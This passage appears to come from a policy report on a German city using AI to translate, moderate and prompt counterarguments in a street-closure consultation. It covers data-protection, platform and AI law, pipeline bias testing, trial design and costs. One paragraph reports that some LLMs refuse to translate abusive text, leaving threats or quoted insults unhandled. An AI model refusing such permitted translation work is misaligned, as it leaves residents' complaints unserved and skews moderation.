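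The 12 tasks included translation, flagging disruptive behaviour and presenting opposing perspectives, which are close to the three functions this report covers. People were most reluctant to have AI summarise contributions or map arguments, and they rated AI fact-checking about as highly as human fact-checking. The experiment is too small to rank the other tasks reliably. About 460 people rated each task under each label, so the penalty for a single task has a margin of error of roughly 0.26 points, almost as large as the average penalty.

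*AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, a project page by collaborators of Mirta Galesic and Joshua Becker, describes an experiment in which people read heated conversations followed by a facilitator's message. The text was identical whether the label named an AI or a human as its author. The page reports that people rated the "AI" lower on both warmth and competence. Those who had seen the "AI" at work in these texts were much less averse to it than those who hadn't, although nobody took part in a live discussion. The page gives no sample size, so it is hard to judge how reliable the result is.

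The penalty has also appeared outside Germany, though not for deliberation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine a political campaign contacting them. In both countries, people found an AI chatbot less acceptable than a human campaigner and more threatening to their autonomy, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. Of the six outcomes, only willingness to take part in the conversation wasn't clearly worse with the chatbot. People also judged outreach more harshly when its stated aim was to persuade them. A city whose prompts aren't meant to change minds should therefore tell people so.

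Once people are in a discussion, an AI label seems to do less harm. In the larger experiment by Vuk and colleagues, a bot moderator made discussions feel slightly less representative, but the effect was almost the same with an AI label (0.19 standard deviations) as without one. Most people in the Finnish trial's automated rooms were satisfied afterwards. But these people had already agreed to take part, and the harm is among those who never register.

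An invitation is better if it says specifically how the city will use AI. Mentioning AI only at the first login would probably bring more people to the login page, but some of them would feel tricked when they got there. "Software translates comments, and a member of staff decides every disputed removal" gives a sceptic more information than "an AI-supported dialogue", and it mentions the human involvement that many people fear will be missing. Nobody has yet shown that such wording reduces the penalty.

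### Political opinions under data protection law

EU law leaves a city less choice about disclosure than the survey results might suggest. When an organisation collects personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires it to tell people what the data are for, who receives them and how long it will keep them. Article 9 prohibits any use of data that reveal political opinions, health, religion or ethnic origin unless one of a short list of exceptions applies.

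Jonas's answer to "Are you for or against the closure?" almost certainly reveals a political opinion, since it concerns a decision his city council will take. Using a classifier to infer his stance from his comments instead of asking him doesn't avoid Article 9 of the GDPR, because the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2022 case from Lithuania that the article also covers information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly.

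The exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" may cover a comment that Jonas knowingly posted for anyone to read. It is a weak basis for a hidden profile built from his comments, and it doesn't cover an answer that only the platform sees. That leaves two realistic exceptions. One is a national or state law that allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest and includes safeguards. A German city would have to find such a provision, often in the law of its federal state, and a general power to consult residents may be too vague.

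The other exception is explicit consent, which must be a clear yes to a specific use. Jonas must also be free to refuse. According to the GDPR's introductory text, consent to a public authority is often invalid because people may feel they have no real choice. The city can address this concern if Jonas loses nothing by refusing and can still read, comment and vote without answering the question. He must be able to withdraw his consent as easily as he gave it. Respect for his autonomy leads to much the same design.

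The city can also avoid storing opinions. It could invite people to reply to random comments. Alternatively, the platform could send one supporting and one opposing comment to Jonas's browser, where he would enter his stance and see the comment that disagrees with it. The browser would then discard his stance without sending it to the city's server. His reply to the comment may still reveal what he thinks, but he has chosen to publish it.

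Translation and moderation raise the same issue less visibly. If a resident writes that she needs her car because she has multiple sclerosis, her comment contains health data, and the platform passes it to every tool that processes comments. Before launch, a city that processes such data on a large scale must assess the risks in writing and decide how to reduce them.

Testing for bias can also require sensitive data, for instance to compare errors between ethnic groups. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, reports that a July 2026 amendment to the Act widened the legal basis for some processing of this kind. Using paired test comments is still simpler because they contain no personal data.

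### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates services that store and publish what their users write, but it may not apply to the city itself. The Act covers services "normally provided for remuneration", and a free consultation funded by taxes may not meet that test. A company that hosts the comments for a fee is more likely to be covered. A sensible city will write the Act's main duties into its own rules either way, because residents shouldn't have fewer rights on an official platform than on a commercial one.

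Some duties apply to every hosting service, while others exempt micro and small enterprises, which have fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million.

| Duty | What the provider has to do | Are small firms exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Explain the moderation rules and tools, including algorithms and human review | No |
| Reports of illegal content | Give people an easy way to submit them, and decide on them promptly | No |
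| Reasons | Tell the author what it restricted, why, whether software was involved and how to challenge the decision | No |
| Complaints | Accept them free of charge for at least six months, and never decide them by software alone | Yes |
| Outside settlement | Tell users that they can take a dispute to a certified independent body, and cooperate with it | Yes |
| Ranking | State the main criteria for recommending content and any options for changing them | Yes |
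| Annual report | Publish figures on moderation | Yes |

Many civic technology suppliers are small enough to qualify for the exemptions. A city-owned company usually doesn't qualify, however few people it employs, because EU rules generally don't count a firm as small if public bodies control a quarter or more of it.

Providers must give reasons when they hide or demote a comment for breaking the rules, as well as when they delete one. This doesn't help Leyla if her acceptable comment ranks 280th because few people voted for it, so she would have to rely on the duty to explain the ranking. That duty also applies to counterargument prompts, because the Act defines a recommender system broadly enough to include software that picks a comment and suggests it to a user. If the provider picks the comment at random, it can easily explain this in one line of its terms.

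### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed some of its deadlines, but did not postpone all of Article 50, which contains the transparency duties. A briefing by the law firm Cobalt, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, says these duties apply from 2 August 2026, and mentions guidelines from the European Commission and a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content.

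Article 50 affects the three functions unequally:

- **Translation.** Developers of systems that generate text have to mark the output in a form that other software can detect. There is an exception for systems that don't substantially alter the meaning of the text they receive. A faithful translation probably falls under it, though a tool that condenses or softens comments may not.
- **Moderation.** A classifier that only gives a comment a score generates no text and holds no conversation, so Article 50 hardly applies. If a chatbot contacts Leyla to discuss her wording, she has to learn at the start that it is a chatbot.
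- **Counterargument prompts.** Showing Jonas a neighbour's comment creates no AI text. If an LLM writes the counterargument, the city may have to disclose this, because Article 50 covers AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest.

The last duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A city whose staff check every LLM-written argument could therefore legally publish these arguments without a label. It should label them anyway, since Jonas has an interest in knowing that no neighbour holds the view he is about to answer.

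None of the three functions counts as high-risk in an ordinary consultation. The closest high-risk use listed in Annex III of the Act is AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. German cities hold local referendums, and if the council put the street plan to a binding vote and the platform showed people counterarguments in the weeks before it, a lawyer could argue that the prompts belong on the list. The city would reply that balanced prompts aren't intended to influence the outcome. If it lost that argument, it couldn't use the Act's exception for minor tasks, because the exception excludes systems that profile individuals, and choosing prompts by a person's stored stance is profiling.

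In video rooms, software that infers anger or boredom from people's voices or faces is high-risk under the same annex. Analysing the words of a transcript is not, because the Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data.

The amendment moved the start of the high-risk duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These duties include human oversight and keeping logs, and a public body must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. The Act's original bans, which have applied since February 2025, cover practices including harmful manipulation and certain kinds of social scoring. A city that used Jonas's civility record on the platform to decide his application for a market stall would risk breaking the ban on social scoring. An independent website's overview, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that the amendment added two further bans, which apply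 from 2 December 2026. Both concern AI-generated sexual material, so they hardly affect a deliberation platform.

### When the moderator is a public body

A German city can't set its own standards of taste as freely as a private forum can, because the constitution's guarantee of free expression binds public authorities directly. That guarantee protects sharp and unfair criticism, and officials have to put up with a good deal of it. Leyla's remark that the planners have never had to sell a loaf of bread is well within the limits.

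The city may still set a purpose for its platform and limit discussion to it. In 2022, Germany's Federal Administrative Court held that a public broadcaster could delete comments unrelated to its programmes from its Facebook page. The city could therefore prohibit off-topic comments in a street consultation, provided moderators apply the rule equally to both sides. Criminal law sets the outer limit on what participants may post, through offences such as threats, insult and incitement to hatred.

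Leaving everything online also carries legal risk. In *Sanchez v. France* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the conviction of a politician who had failed to remove other people's hateful comments from his Facebook page.

American law is much stricter with public moderators. When a US public body opens a space for comments on a subject, its rules must be reasonable and favour no viewpoint, and courts treat a ban on giving offence as favouring a viewpoint. In *Ison v. Madison Local School District* (2021), a federal appeals court struck down a school board's rules against "abusive", "antagonistic" and "personally directed" remarks at its meetings. An American city could therefore well lose in court if it deleted comments for breaking a rule such as "Criticise the proposal, not the person who made it", which is sound advice for a deliberation in Germany.

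Another US ruling, *PETA v. Tabak* (2024), concerns automatic filters. The National Institutes of Health, a federal research agency, had set its social media pages to hide comments containing words such as "animal" and "testing", to keep out off-topic posts by animal rights campaigners. An appeals court found this unreasonable, partly because many of the agency's own posts were about research on animals. A keyword filter can't distinguish off-topic comments from relevant ones. American organisers face less legal risk if they remove only threats and other unlawful content, and otherwise rely on invitations to rephrase.

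In both countries, these limits probably still bind a city that hires a company to moderate if the company applies the city's rules on its behalf.

### Suppliers, retention and hosting

Under the GDPR, a city remains responsible for the comments it sends to a translation or moderation service. The city needs a contract that requires the supplier to use the text only on the city's instructions, name its subcontractors, delete the data when the work is done and allow inspections. A supplier that trains its own models on residents' comments is using them for its own purposes and would need its own legal basis, which it would rarely have for comments that express political opinions.

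Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes public institutions that have too few technical staff to evaluate what they buy, and that routinely waive their contractual right to audit algorithms or use it poorly. Weinberg proposes making a real audit a condition of renewing the contract. Small cities cannot rely on certification instead, because no recognised certificate exists for AI tools in deliberation. Cities that use the same software could share an auditor.

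Weinberg also warns of dependence on a few companies, which can change their terms or a model's behaviour without asking. A city should be able to export all comments, translations and moderation decisions in an open format, and the contract should require notice before the model changes.

Hosting in the EU makes compliance simpler but doesn't guarantee it. An American parent company may have to hand over data that its European subsidiary stores, and support staff may be able to open the files from another continent. The contract should therefore cover who can access the data as well as where it is stored. The Commission's eTranslation service and a classifier run on the city's own machines both avoid the problem.

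The GDPR sets no fixed periods for keeping data, only the rule that an organisation may not keep them longer than it needs them. These periods would be defensible for the street consultation:

| Data | How long to keep them | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text at an outside supplier | Until it has returned the translation or score | The supplier has no further use for it |
| Drafts that people never posted | Not at all | The author decided against publishing |
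| A participant's stance | Until the debate closes or consent ends | It serves only to choose prompts |
| Toxicity scores and moderators' decisions | Six months, or until any appeal ends | Authors need them to complain |
| Published comments and the originals of translations | As long as the planning file | They are part of the public record |

The first retention period is hard to secure because some LLM suppliers keep what customers send them for several weeks to detect misuse, unless the customer negotiates an exception. The third conflicts with research into lasting effects. If the city wants to know whether prompts still affect people six months later, it has to keep individual records for longer and must ask for permission at the start.

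### Three short notices

People seldom read a privacy policy before commenting on a street, so the city needs a few sentences at the point where each function affects someone, as well as a full policy for those who want it. The supplier's name and the dates in these drafts are placeholders.

| Function | Notice | What a participant may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | "Software from [supplier] translated this comment from Turkish. Nobody has checked it. You can read the original or report a mistake." | Reading translations, and having software translate their own comments. Others then see the original, or the author's own version. |
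| Moderation | "Software checks every comment against our rules and may hold yours until a member of staff has read it. Only a person can reject it. We will then tell you which rule it broke and how to appeal." | The automatic check, if they are willing to wait for a person to read the comment. Nobody can opt out of the rules. |
| Counterargument prompt | "May we store your view on the closure until 30 June? We would use it only to show you comments from people who disagree, drawn at random from a list that staff have checked. We are not trying to change your mind. You can take part fully without answering." | The question, the storage of the answer, and all prompts, at any time. |

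The translation notice belongs beside each translated comment. Before her first contribution, Leyla should also see a version that explains where her text will go. The moderation notice fits under the "send" button. The third notice is a request for consent, so it needs "Yes" and "No" options of equal size, with neither preselected.

A professional should translate the platform's notices into every language used on it, since a machine translation error in a consent request could make the consent invalid. If a user clicks "No", the platform should remember that and not ask again at the next login. Storing the refusal doesn't reveal which side of the debate the user is on.

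## Testing the three functions together before and during use

A city can meet every legal duty and still misrepresent some of its residents, because each program on the platform uses the previous one's output. If the platform mistranslates Leyla's comment, the moderation program and the stance classifier may classify something she never wrote. Testing the three functions separately misses such errors.

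### Moderating before or after translation

The platform can score either Leyla's Turkish original or its German translation for toxicity, and this choice affects whose comments it flags. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which presents translation models for 1,600 languages, distinguishes between added toxicity, which appears only in the translation, and deleted toxicity, which the translation loses. If the platform scores translations, it can hold a polite comment because of added toxicity. It can also miss an insult that was lost in translation, which readers of the original will still see.

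*Translate, then Detect* (2025) compares translating text into English and using an English classifier with using a classifier that can handle the original language, across 17 languages. Translating first worked better in 13 of 16 languages when the original-language classifier was trained on a different kind of text from the text it was classifying, but in only 3 of 7 when it was trained on the same kind. Translation also helped more in languages with a lot of online text, so speakers of languages with little online text gain least from it.

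These results measure how well a program ranks toxic texts above acceptable ones, not how many acceptable comments it flags at a given threshold. The tests included Turkish but not Kurmanji, and every translation was into English. A German city therefore has to test both orders on the languages its participants use.

Some LLMs refuse to translate abusive text. If the platform treats the refusal as a translation, a threat could get a low toxicity score because the refusal is polite. A resident's complaint that quotes an insult could also go untranslated. The platform should send every refusal to a person.

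*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) advises treating translation as a design choice, not as neutral preparation. The safest design for a small consultation is to score both the original comment and its translation, and have a bilingual moderator read any comment on which the scores disagree. Holding a comment whenever either version scores high would be unfair to people whose comments need translation, because only they would face both checks. If each check independently flagged 5% of acceptable comments by mistake, the two together would flag almost 10%.

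### When translation changes a speaker's side

Translation can also reverse a writer's position. *XNLIeu* (2024) gives an example in which software translated "No, I live off campus" into Basque as "I don't live off campus". A similar error could turn Leyla's objection to the street closure into support for it, and the platform might then show her comment to another opponent as a counterargument.

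Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026), in *Biases in Translation*, tested whether 12 multilingual models preserve stance, and none did so reliably in every language direction tested. They point out that the usual translation scores reward similar wording and content, so a system can score well while changing the opinions a text expresses. Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation*, also found that translation systems, including modern LLMs, can change which label a text should receive.

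Shafiabadi and Yvon use two standard statistical tests that a city could also use. One of them, McNemar's test, looks only at the comments whose stance changed. Suppose bilingual residents label the stance of 200 Turkish comments, and other people label the German translations. In this invented example, 18 comments change from "against" to "in favour" and 6 change the other way. The test statistic is

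(18 − 6)² ÷ (18 + 6) = 6.0

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so the translations are probably biased towards the closure. If 12 comments had changed in each direction, the statistic would be zero even though the software had misrepresented the same 24 people. The city should therefore also check the total number of changes.

A stance classifier adds its own errors, and they may be more common in smaller languages. *DimStance* (2026) tests how well models measure the feelings behind a stance in five languages and reports persistent difficulties in the languages with few resources.

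### How small errors add up

In the following invented example, a comment passes if it has an adequate translation, moderation doesn't wrongly hold it, and the classifier recognises its stance. Most readers don't need a translation of majority-language comments, so the first figure for those comments is 1.00.

| Chance of | Majority language | Minority language |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate translation | 1.00 | 0.92 |
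| No wrongful hold | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Correct stance | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Passing all three | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The last row multiplies the three figures above it, which assumes that failing one step doesn't change the chance of failing another. No single step has a gap of more than 8 percentage points, but the gap in the last row is 14 points.

The next table shows what different repairs would achieve. Each of the first three raises one minority-language figure to the majority's level. In the last two, all authors state their own position, and the platform records it correctly 98% of the time.

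| Repair | Majority passing | Minority passing | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 56.9% | 14.1 |
| Bilingual review of held comments | 71.0% | 60.1% | 11.0 |
| Bilingual correction of translations | 71.0% | 61.9% | 9.2 |
| Equally accurate stance detection | 71.0% | 62.0% | 9.1 |
| Authors state their own position | 94.1% | 82.0% | 12.0 |
| Authors state their position, and translations are corrected | 94.1% | 89.2% | 4.9 |

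Among the single repairs, equalizing stance detection narrows the gap most, but its lead over correcting translations is too small to matter. Correcting translations is the better choice because it can also prevent errors in moderation and stance detection. If it also halved the minority's disadvantage in both, 66% of minority-language comments would pass and the gap would shrink to about 5 points.

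Asking authors for their position helps everyone and is worth doing, but most of the gap remains and many people may not answer. About 35% of the comments in a collection from the Conference on the Future of Europe had a stance label from their own authors, according to *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023).

Errors at different steps are rarely independent, because a sarcastic comment in dialect, for example, may fail at every step. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, 74% of majority-language comments and 68% of minority-language comments would pass. If no comment had more than one error, the figures would be 70% and 51%. The same error rates at each step could therefore produce a gap of anywhere from 6 to 19 percentage points. To measure the actual gap, the city has to send the same comments through the whole system and count how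 many pass.

The three types of failure also differ in seriousness. A wrongful hold silences someone, while a stance error usually sends a visible comment to the wrong reader. The city should report each type separately as well as the total.

### Reber's principles as audit questions

A democratic audit should examine more than error rates. In *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, the philosopher Bernard Reber proposes five principles with 19 indicators for judging AI in citizen participation. The principles and indicators are part of Democratic Commons, a project in which more than thirty researchers work with people who run civic platforms. Reber started from the principles of V-Dem, an international project that measures democracy in different countries, and added pluralism and responsibility.

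Reber turns one indicator, equal participation and consideration, into questions about AI. For moderation, Reber asks whether the AI discriminates against certain groups and whether it is "more severe on certain ideas". For translation, Reber asks whether the AI serves some groups or languages better and whether it alters certain ideas. Counterargument prompts are closest to what Reber calls facilitation, for which Reber asks whether the AI favours certain ideas or groups. The table includes these questions and adds similar ones for the other indicators.

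| Principle and indicators | Translation | Moderation | Counterargument prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participation:** free access; equal consideration; diversity of participants | Are some languages, groups or ideas translated less accurately? | Is it harsher on certain groups or ideas? | Does each side and language group receive prompts, and appear in them, at a fair rate? |
| **Pluralism:** recognition of political pluralism; recognition of ethical pluralism; identification of all positions | Do political and moral terms keep their meaning? | Does it hold back lawful but unpopular positions? | Do they cover all the main positions, or only two? |
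| **Responsibilities:** participants' capacities; sincere commitment; accountability; responsiveness | Can authors correct mistakes? | Who decides appeals, and how quickly? | Can people find out why they received a prompt, and can authors answer replies? |
| **Deliberation:** number of exchanges; civility; justification; changes of position; room for individual and collective deliberation; room for ethical and political deliberation | Do people reply across languages? | Does civility improve without a loss of reasons or moral objections? | Do replies address the other side's reasons, and do people have time to think? |
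| **Agreement and disagreement:** whether the process provides for them; whether participants accept them as legitimate; whether democratic means exist to reach them | Do the final recommendations match in every language? | Does the final count include the positions in removed comments? | Can people keep disagreeing without further pressure? |

The indicators have no pass marks, so the city has to set its own. Reber also asks whether positions change. The city should record this but not treat it as a measure of success. Other indicators depend mostly on people, because no software setting can make the council answer residents' recommendations or make participants sincere.

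Reber groups possible unfairness into bias against social groups, political positions and languages. These biases can overlap. If most Turkish-speaking participants are shopkeepers who oppose the closure, poor Turkish translation weakens the case against the closure even if the software has no political slant. An audit should therefore compare supporters and opponents within each language, as well as the languages themselves.

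In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) offer a model for such a comparison. They had five LLMs translate speeches from the European Parliament in 420 language directions and compared the results with existing translations. Because scores for different directions aren't comparable, they ranked eight party groups within each direction, from 0 points for the worst-translated group to 7 for the best, and then combined the points. The large parties of the left and right got better translations than outsider parties. The speeches were from 2011 and the models were small or medium-sized, so today's best systems may do better. Outsider parties may also speak in ways that are harder to translate, but their supporters would be at a disadvantage whatever the cause.

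### Offline checks and a pilot

The city should first test the system without showing its output to residents. It can reuse the 200 comments per language from the translation test, provided they represent supporters and opponents equally, and have bilingual residents label each comment's stance and any abuse. The sample should also include informal comments, because *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) argues that LLMs trained largely on formal texts may misinterpret or overlook less formal comments from marginalised groups. The city then runs every comment through the whole system twice, once with moderation before translation and once with moderation after it.

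The next step is a week-long pilot with perhaps 40 people. Half should write in a minority language, and some should use screen readers. This is too few people to measure the effect of the AI, but enough to find broken buttons and notices that participants don't understand. Staff should sit beside some participants and compare what is on the screen with what the system records. This check would have caught the fault that kept the Stanford platform's nudges off participants' screens.

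The city should repeat the offline check whenever it changes any part of the system. A new translation model can change toxicity scores even if the moderation program stays the same. During the consultation, staff can run the same 100 labelled comments through the system every week to detect changes that the supplier hasn't announced.

### A randomised trial

Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, in *DELIBERATION.IO*, describe an open-source platform whose developers tested several features in randomised experiments, each on its own. This is better evidence than most platforms have, but it can't reveal problems that arise when features work together. To test the three functions as a package, the city could randomly assign discussion groups to three versions:

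1. **No AI.** Bilingual staff translate the comments, moderators read all of them, and nobody receives prompts.
2. **AI with random selection.** Software translates and screens comments, and prompts invite people to answer a randomly chosen comment.
3. **AI with stance selection.** Everything is the same as in the second version, except that the prompts show comments from the other side.

The no-AI version still needs human translation and moderation, since the city shouldn't exclude Leyla or expose people to abuse for the sake of an experiment. Comparing the third version with the first measures the combined effect of the three AI functions, and comparing it with the second shows whether choosing comments by stance adds anything, which the adhocracy+ trial left uncertain.

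This design can't separate the effect of translation from that of moderation. To do that, researchers would need to switch each of the three functions on and off independently, which makes eight versions. Detecting an interaction between two functions would also require about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size from one function. Several cities using the same software could run such a trial together.

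Before the trial, the city should publish its main measure, the groups it will compare, the length of the trial and the results that would lead to changes. Otherwise, staff could look through 20 measures afterwards and report only the two that improved. A reasonable main measure is the share of participants who respond at least once, without being prompted, to a reason from the other side. Coders should judge this without knowing which version each person used. Secondary measures could include replies between languages, satisfaction and the share of people who leave, each reported by language and side.

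### How many people the trial needs

Suppose the city expects 30% of participants to meet the main measure without AI and wants a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 40%. With the usual 5% limit for false alarms, the number of people needed in each version is roughly

7.84 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 353

People in the same discussion influence each other, so ten members of one group provide less information than ten people in separate groups. To correct for this, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the group size and ρ measures how alike members of a group are. With groups of 10 and an assumed ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45. Each version then needs about 512 people, or 52 full groups, for a total of 1,560 people across the three versions. To allow for a fifth dropping out, the city should recruit 1,950.

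A city with 600 participants would have only 200 people per version, so it could reliably detect a rise from 30% only if the rise was to at least about 46%. Testing two versions instead of three would lower that threshold to about 43%. The city could also share the trial with other cities. The worst option would be to run the small trial and treat "no significant difference" as proof that the AI does no harm.

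About six months later, the city should hold a debate without prompts to find out whether any effect has lasted. If only half of the participants respond, the follow-up can detect only larger effects, and the people who return may be those who enjoyed the first debate most. The city should therefore compare response rates between the versions before it interprets the answers.

### Results that should lead to repair or removal

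The limits in this table are examples, and the city should set its own before it sees any results.

| Result | What the city should do |
|---|---|
| A language group's overall pass rate is clearly more than 5 points below the majority's | Have people check all its translations and holds until a new test shows a smaller gap |
| Translation shifts stance towards one side | Stop detecting stance from translations and ask authors for their position |
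| Stance selection has no useful advantage over random selection | Remove stance detection and delete the stored opinions |
| Random prompts have no useful advantage over no prompts | Remove the prompts |
| One side or language group leaves clearly more often with AI | Pause the function that seems responsible and interview people who left |
| The system publishes private data or sends people degrading prompts | Switch off the function immediately and investigate |

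"No useful advantage" needs a definition, such as a gain of less than 3 percentage points. If the result is a gain of 2 points with a margin of error of 8, the trial hasn't settled the question, and the city has to decide who bears the burden of proof. For stance selection, it should fall on the function's defenders, because the function requires the platform to store political opinions. Removing translation would exclude people, so the city should replace faulty software with human translators rather than just switch it off.

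### Who decides on the settings

Someone has to choose the thresholds, glossary, ranking rule and wording of prompts. Organisers are answerable to the public, but they may favour the city's plan. Suppliers know the software best but have a commercial interest in presenting it well. Independent auditors can find errors, but they have no special authority to decide how many wrongful holds are acceptable to reduce abuse. Participants are affected by the settings, though most have little time to study them.

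*From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning et al., 2026) proposes a larger role for participants. Under the common "human-in-the-loop" approach, an operator supervises an AI system but often can't question its purpose. "Society-in-the-loop" adds society's values, but may assume that everyone shares them. The paper's alternative, "democracy-in-the-loop", gives participants continuing opportunities to challenge an AI system and help change it. It relies on "meaningful frictions", deliberate interruptions that make people stop and examine what the software is doing.

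About 70 people tried this in 2024 at workshops in Brussels, Kraków, Madrid and Dublin. They discussed how the EU should support workers as AI changes the labour market, with help from a GPT-4 chatbot that drew on 30 disclosed sources. Participants had to agree on each question before a facilitator typed it in, which led several groups to discuss what they wanted to know instead of going straight to solutions. A 30-question quiz also assigned each person one of eight profiles, such as "technology skeptic", which influenced the chatbot's answers. Many participants objected that the profiles were simplistic and divisive, and other platforms that sort people by stance may face the same objection.

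People also disagreed about which sources to trust. People in Kraków rejected government sources, while some in Madrid were uneasy about news media. A city can't assume that everyone will see its official briefing as neutral.

The workshops show that ordinary participants can criticise an AI system's design, but not that this improves decisions. There was no comparison group, the evidence came from field notes and facilitators' recollections, and the organisers had helped to design the tool. In Brussels, about half the participants came from policymaking bodies, and the Kraków group consisted of economics students. Ohren and colleagues acknowledge that whoever designs the frictions could use them to manipulate people.

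For the street consultation, a panel of perhaps 15 residents, drawn by lot from each side and language group, could choose the settings that involve value judgements. The supplier would explain what is possible, an independent auditor would test the result, and the city would remain legally responsible. The panel shouldn't be able to waive equal treatment, because a German-speaking majority might accept poor Turkish translation to save money. The panel can revise the settings between rounds, but they should stay fixed during a trial because changes would make the results hard to interpret.

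This arrangement is easier to check when the platform's code and settings are public. Pei and colleagues publish their platform's code, and a short configuration file records which features an organiser has used and in what order. A city could publish this file for its own consultation. Open code alone isn't enough, because it doesn't show how an outside company's LLM behaves.

### What the AI saves

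Published cost comparisons are scarce. Ohren and colleagues expect AI to reduce translation costs, especially in assemblies with members from several countries, but give no amounts. Gelauff and colleagues list savings on travel, venues and moderator training, also without amounts, and note that recruitment and coordination still cost money. The following estimates assume that staff cost €40 an hour, professional translation costs €0.15 a word, comments are 60 words long, and staff need one minute to moderate a comment and two minutes to check a translation. The estimates exclude software fees.

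| Task | People only | People working with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate 300 comments | 5 hours, €200 | Less than half an hour, €15 |
| Moderate 10,000 comments | 167 hours, €6,700 | 13 hours, €500 |
| Translate 300 comments into one language | €2,700 | 10 hours of checking, €400 |
| Translate 10,000 comments into one language | €90,000 | 333 hours of checking, €13,300 |
| Moderate 24 live rooms for a weekend | 24 moderators, €15,400 | 6 supervisors and helpers, €3,800 |

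The moderation figures use the middle threshold from the earlier example, at which staff read about 7.5% of comments. Translation offers the largest savings, even if a bilingual person checks every comment. The price of live interpreting is harder to estimate because it depends on the languages, the equipment and how many interpreters take turns.

Savings on live moderation can be small compared with other costs. The 237 people who used the Stanford platform in the Finnish trial received €200 each, or €47,400, about three times the estimated cost of 24 human moderators. The savings matter more at very large events. Gelauff and colleagues record 1,736 hours of scheduled room time for the discussion of bullying in the metaverse. Human moderators would have cost about €69,000 for that time, excluding training and preparation.

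Testing translation by having two bilingual people check 200 translations in each of three languages takes 40 hours and costs €1,600. For a consultation with 300 comments, this is four times the cost of checking every translation into one language by hand. A small city should therefore translate comments with software, have people check every translation, and moderate without AI. Automated moderation and formal tests make more sense for a city that expects thousands of comments or can share the cost with others.
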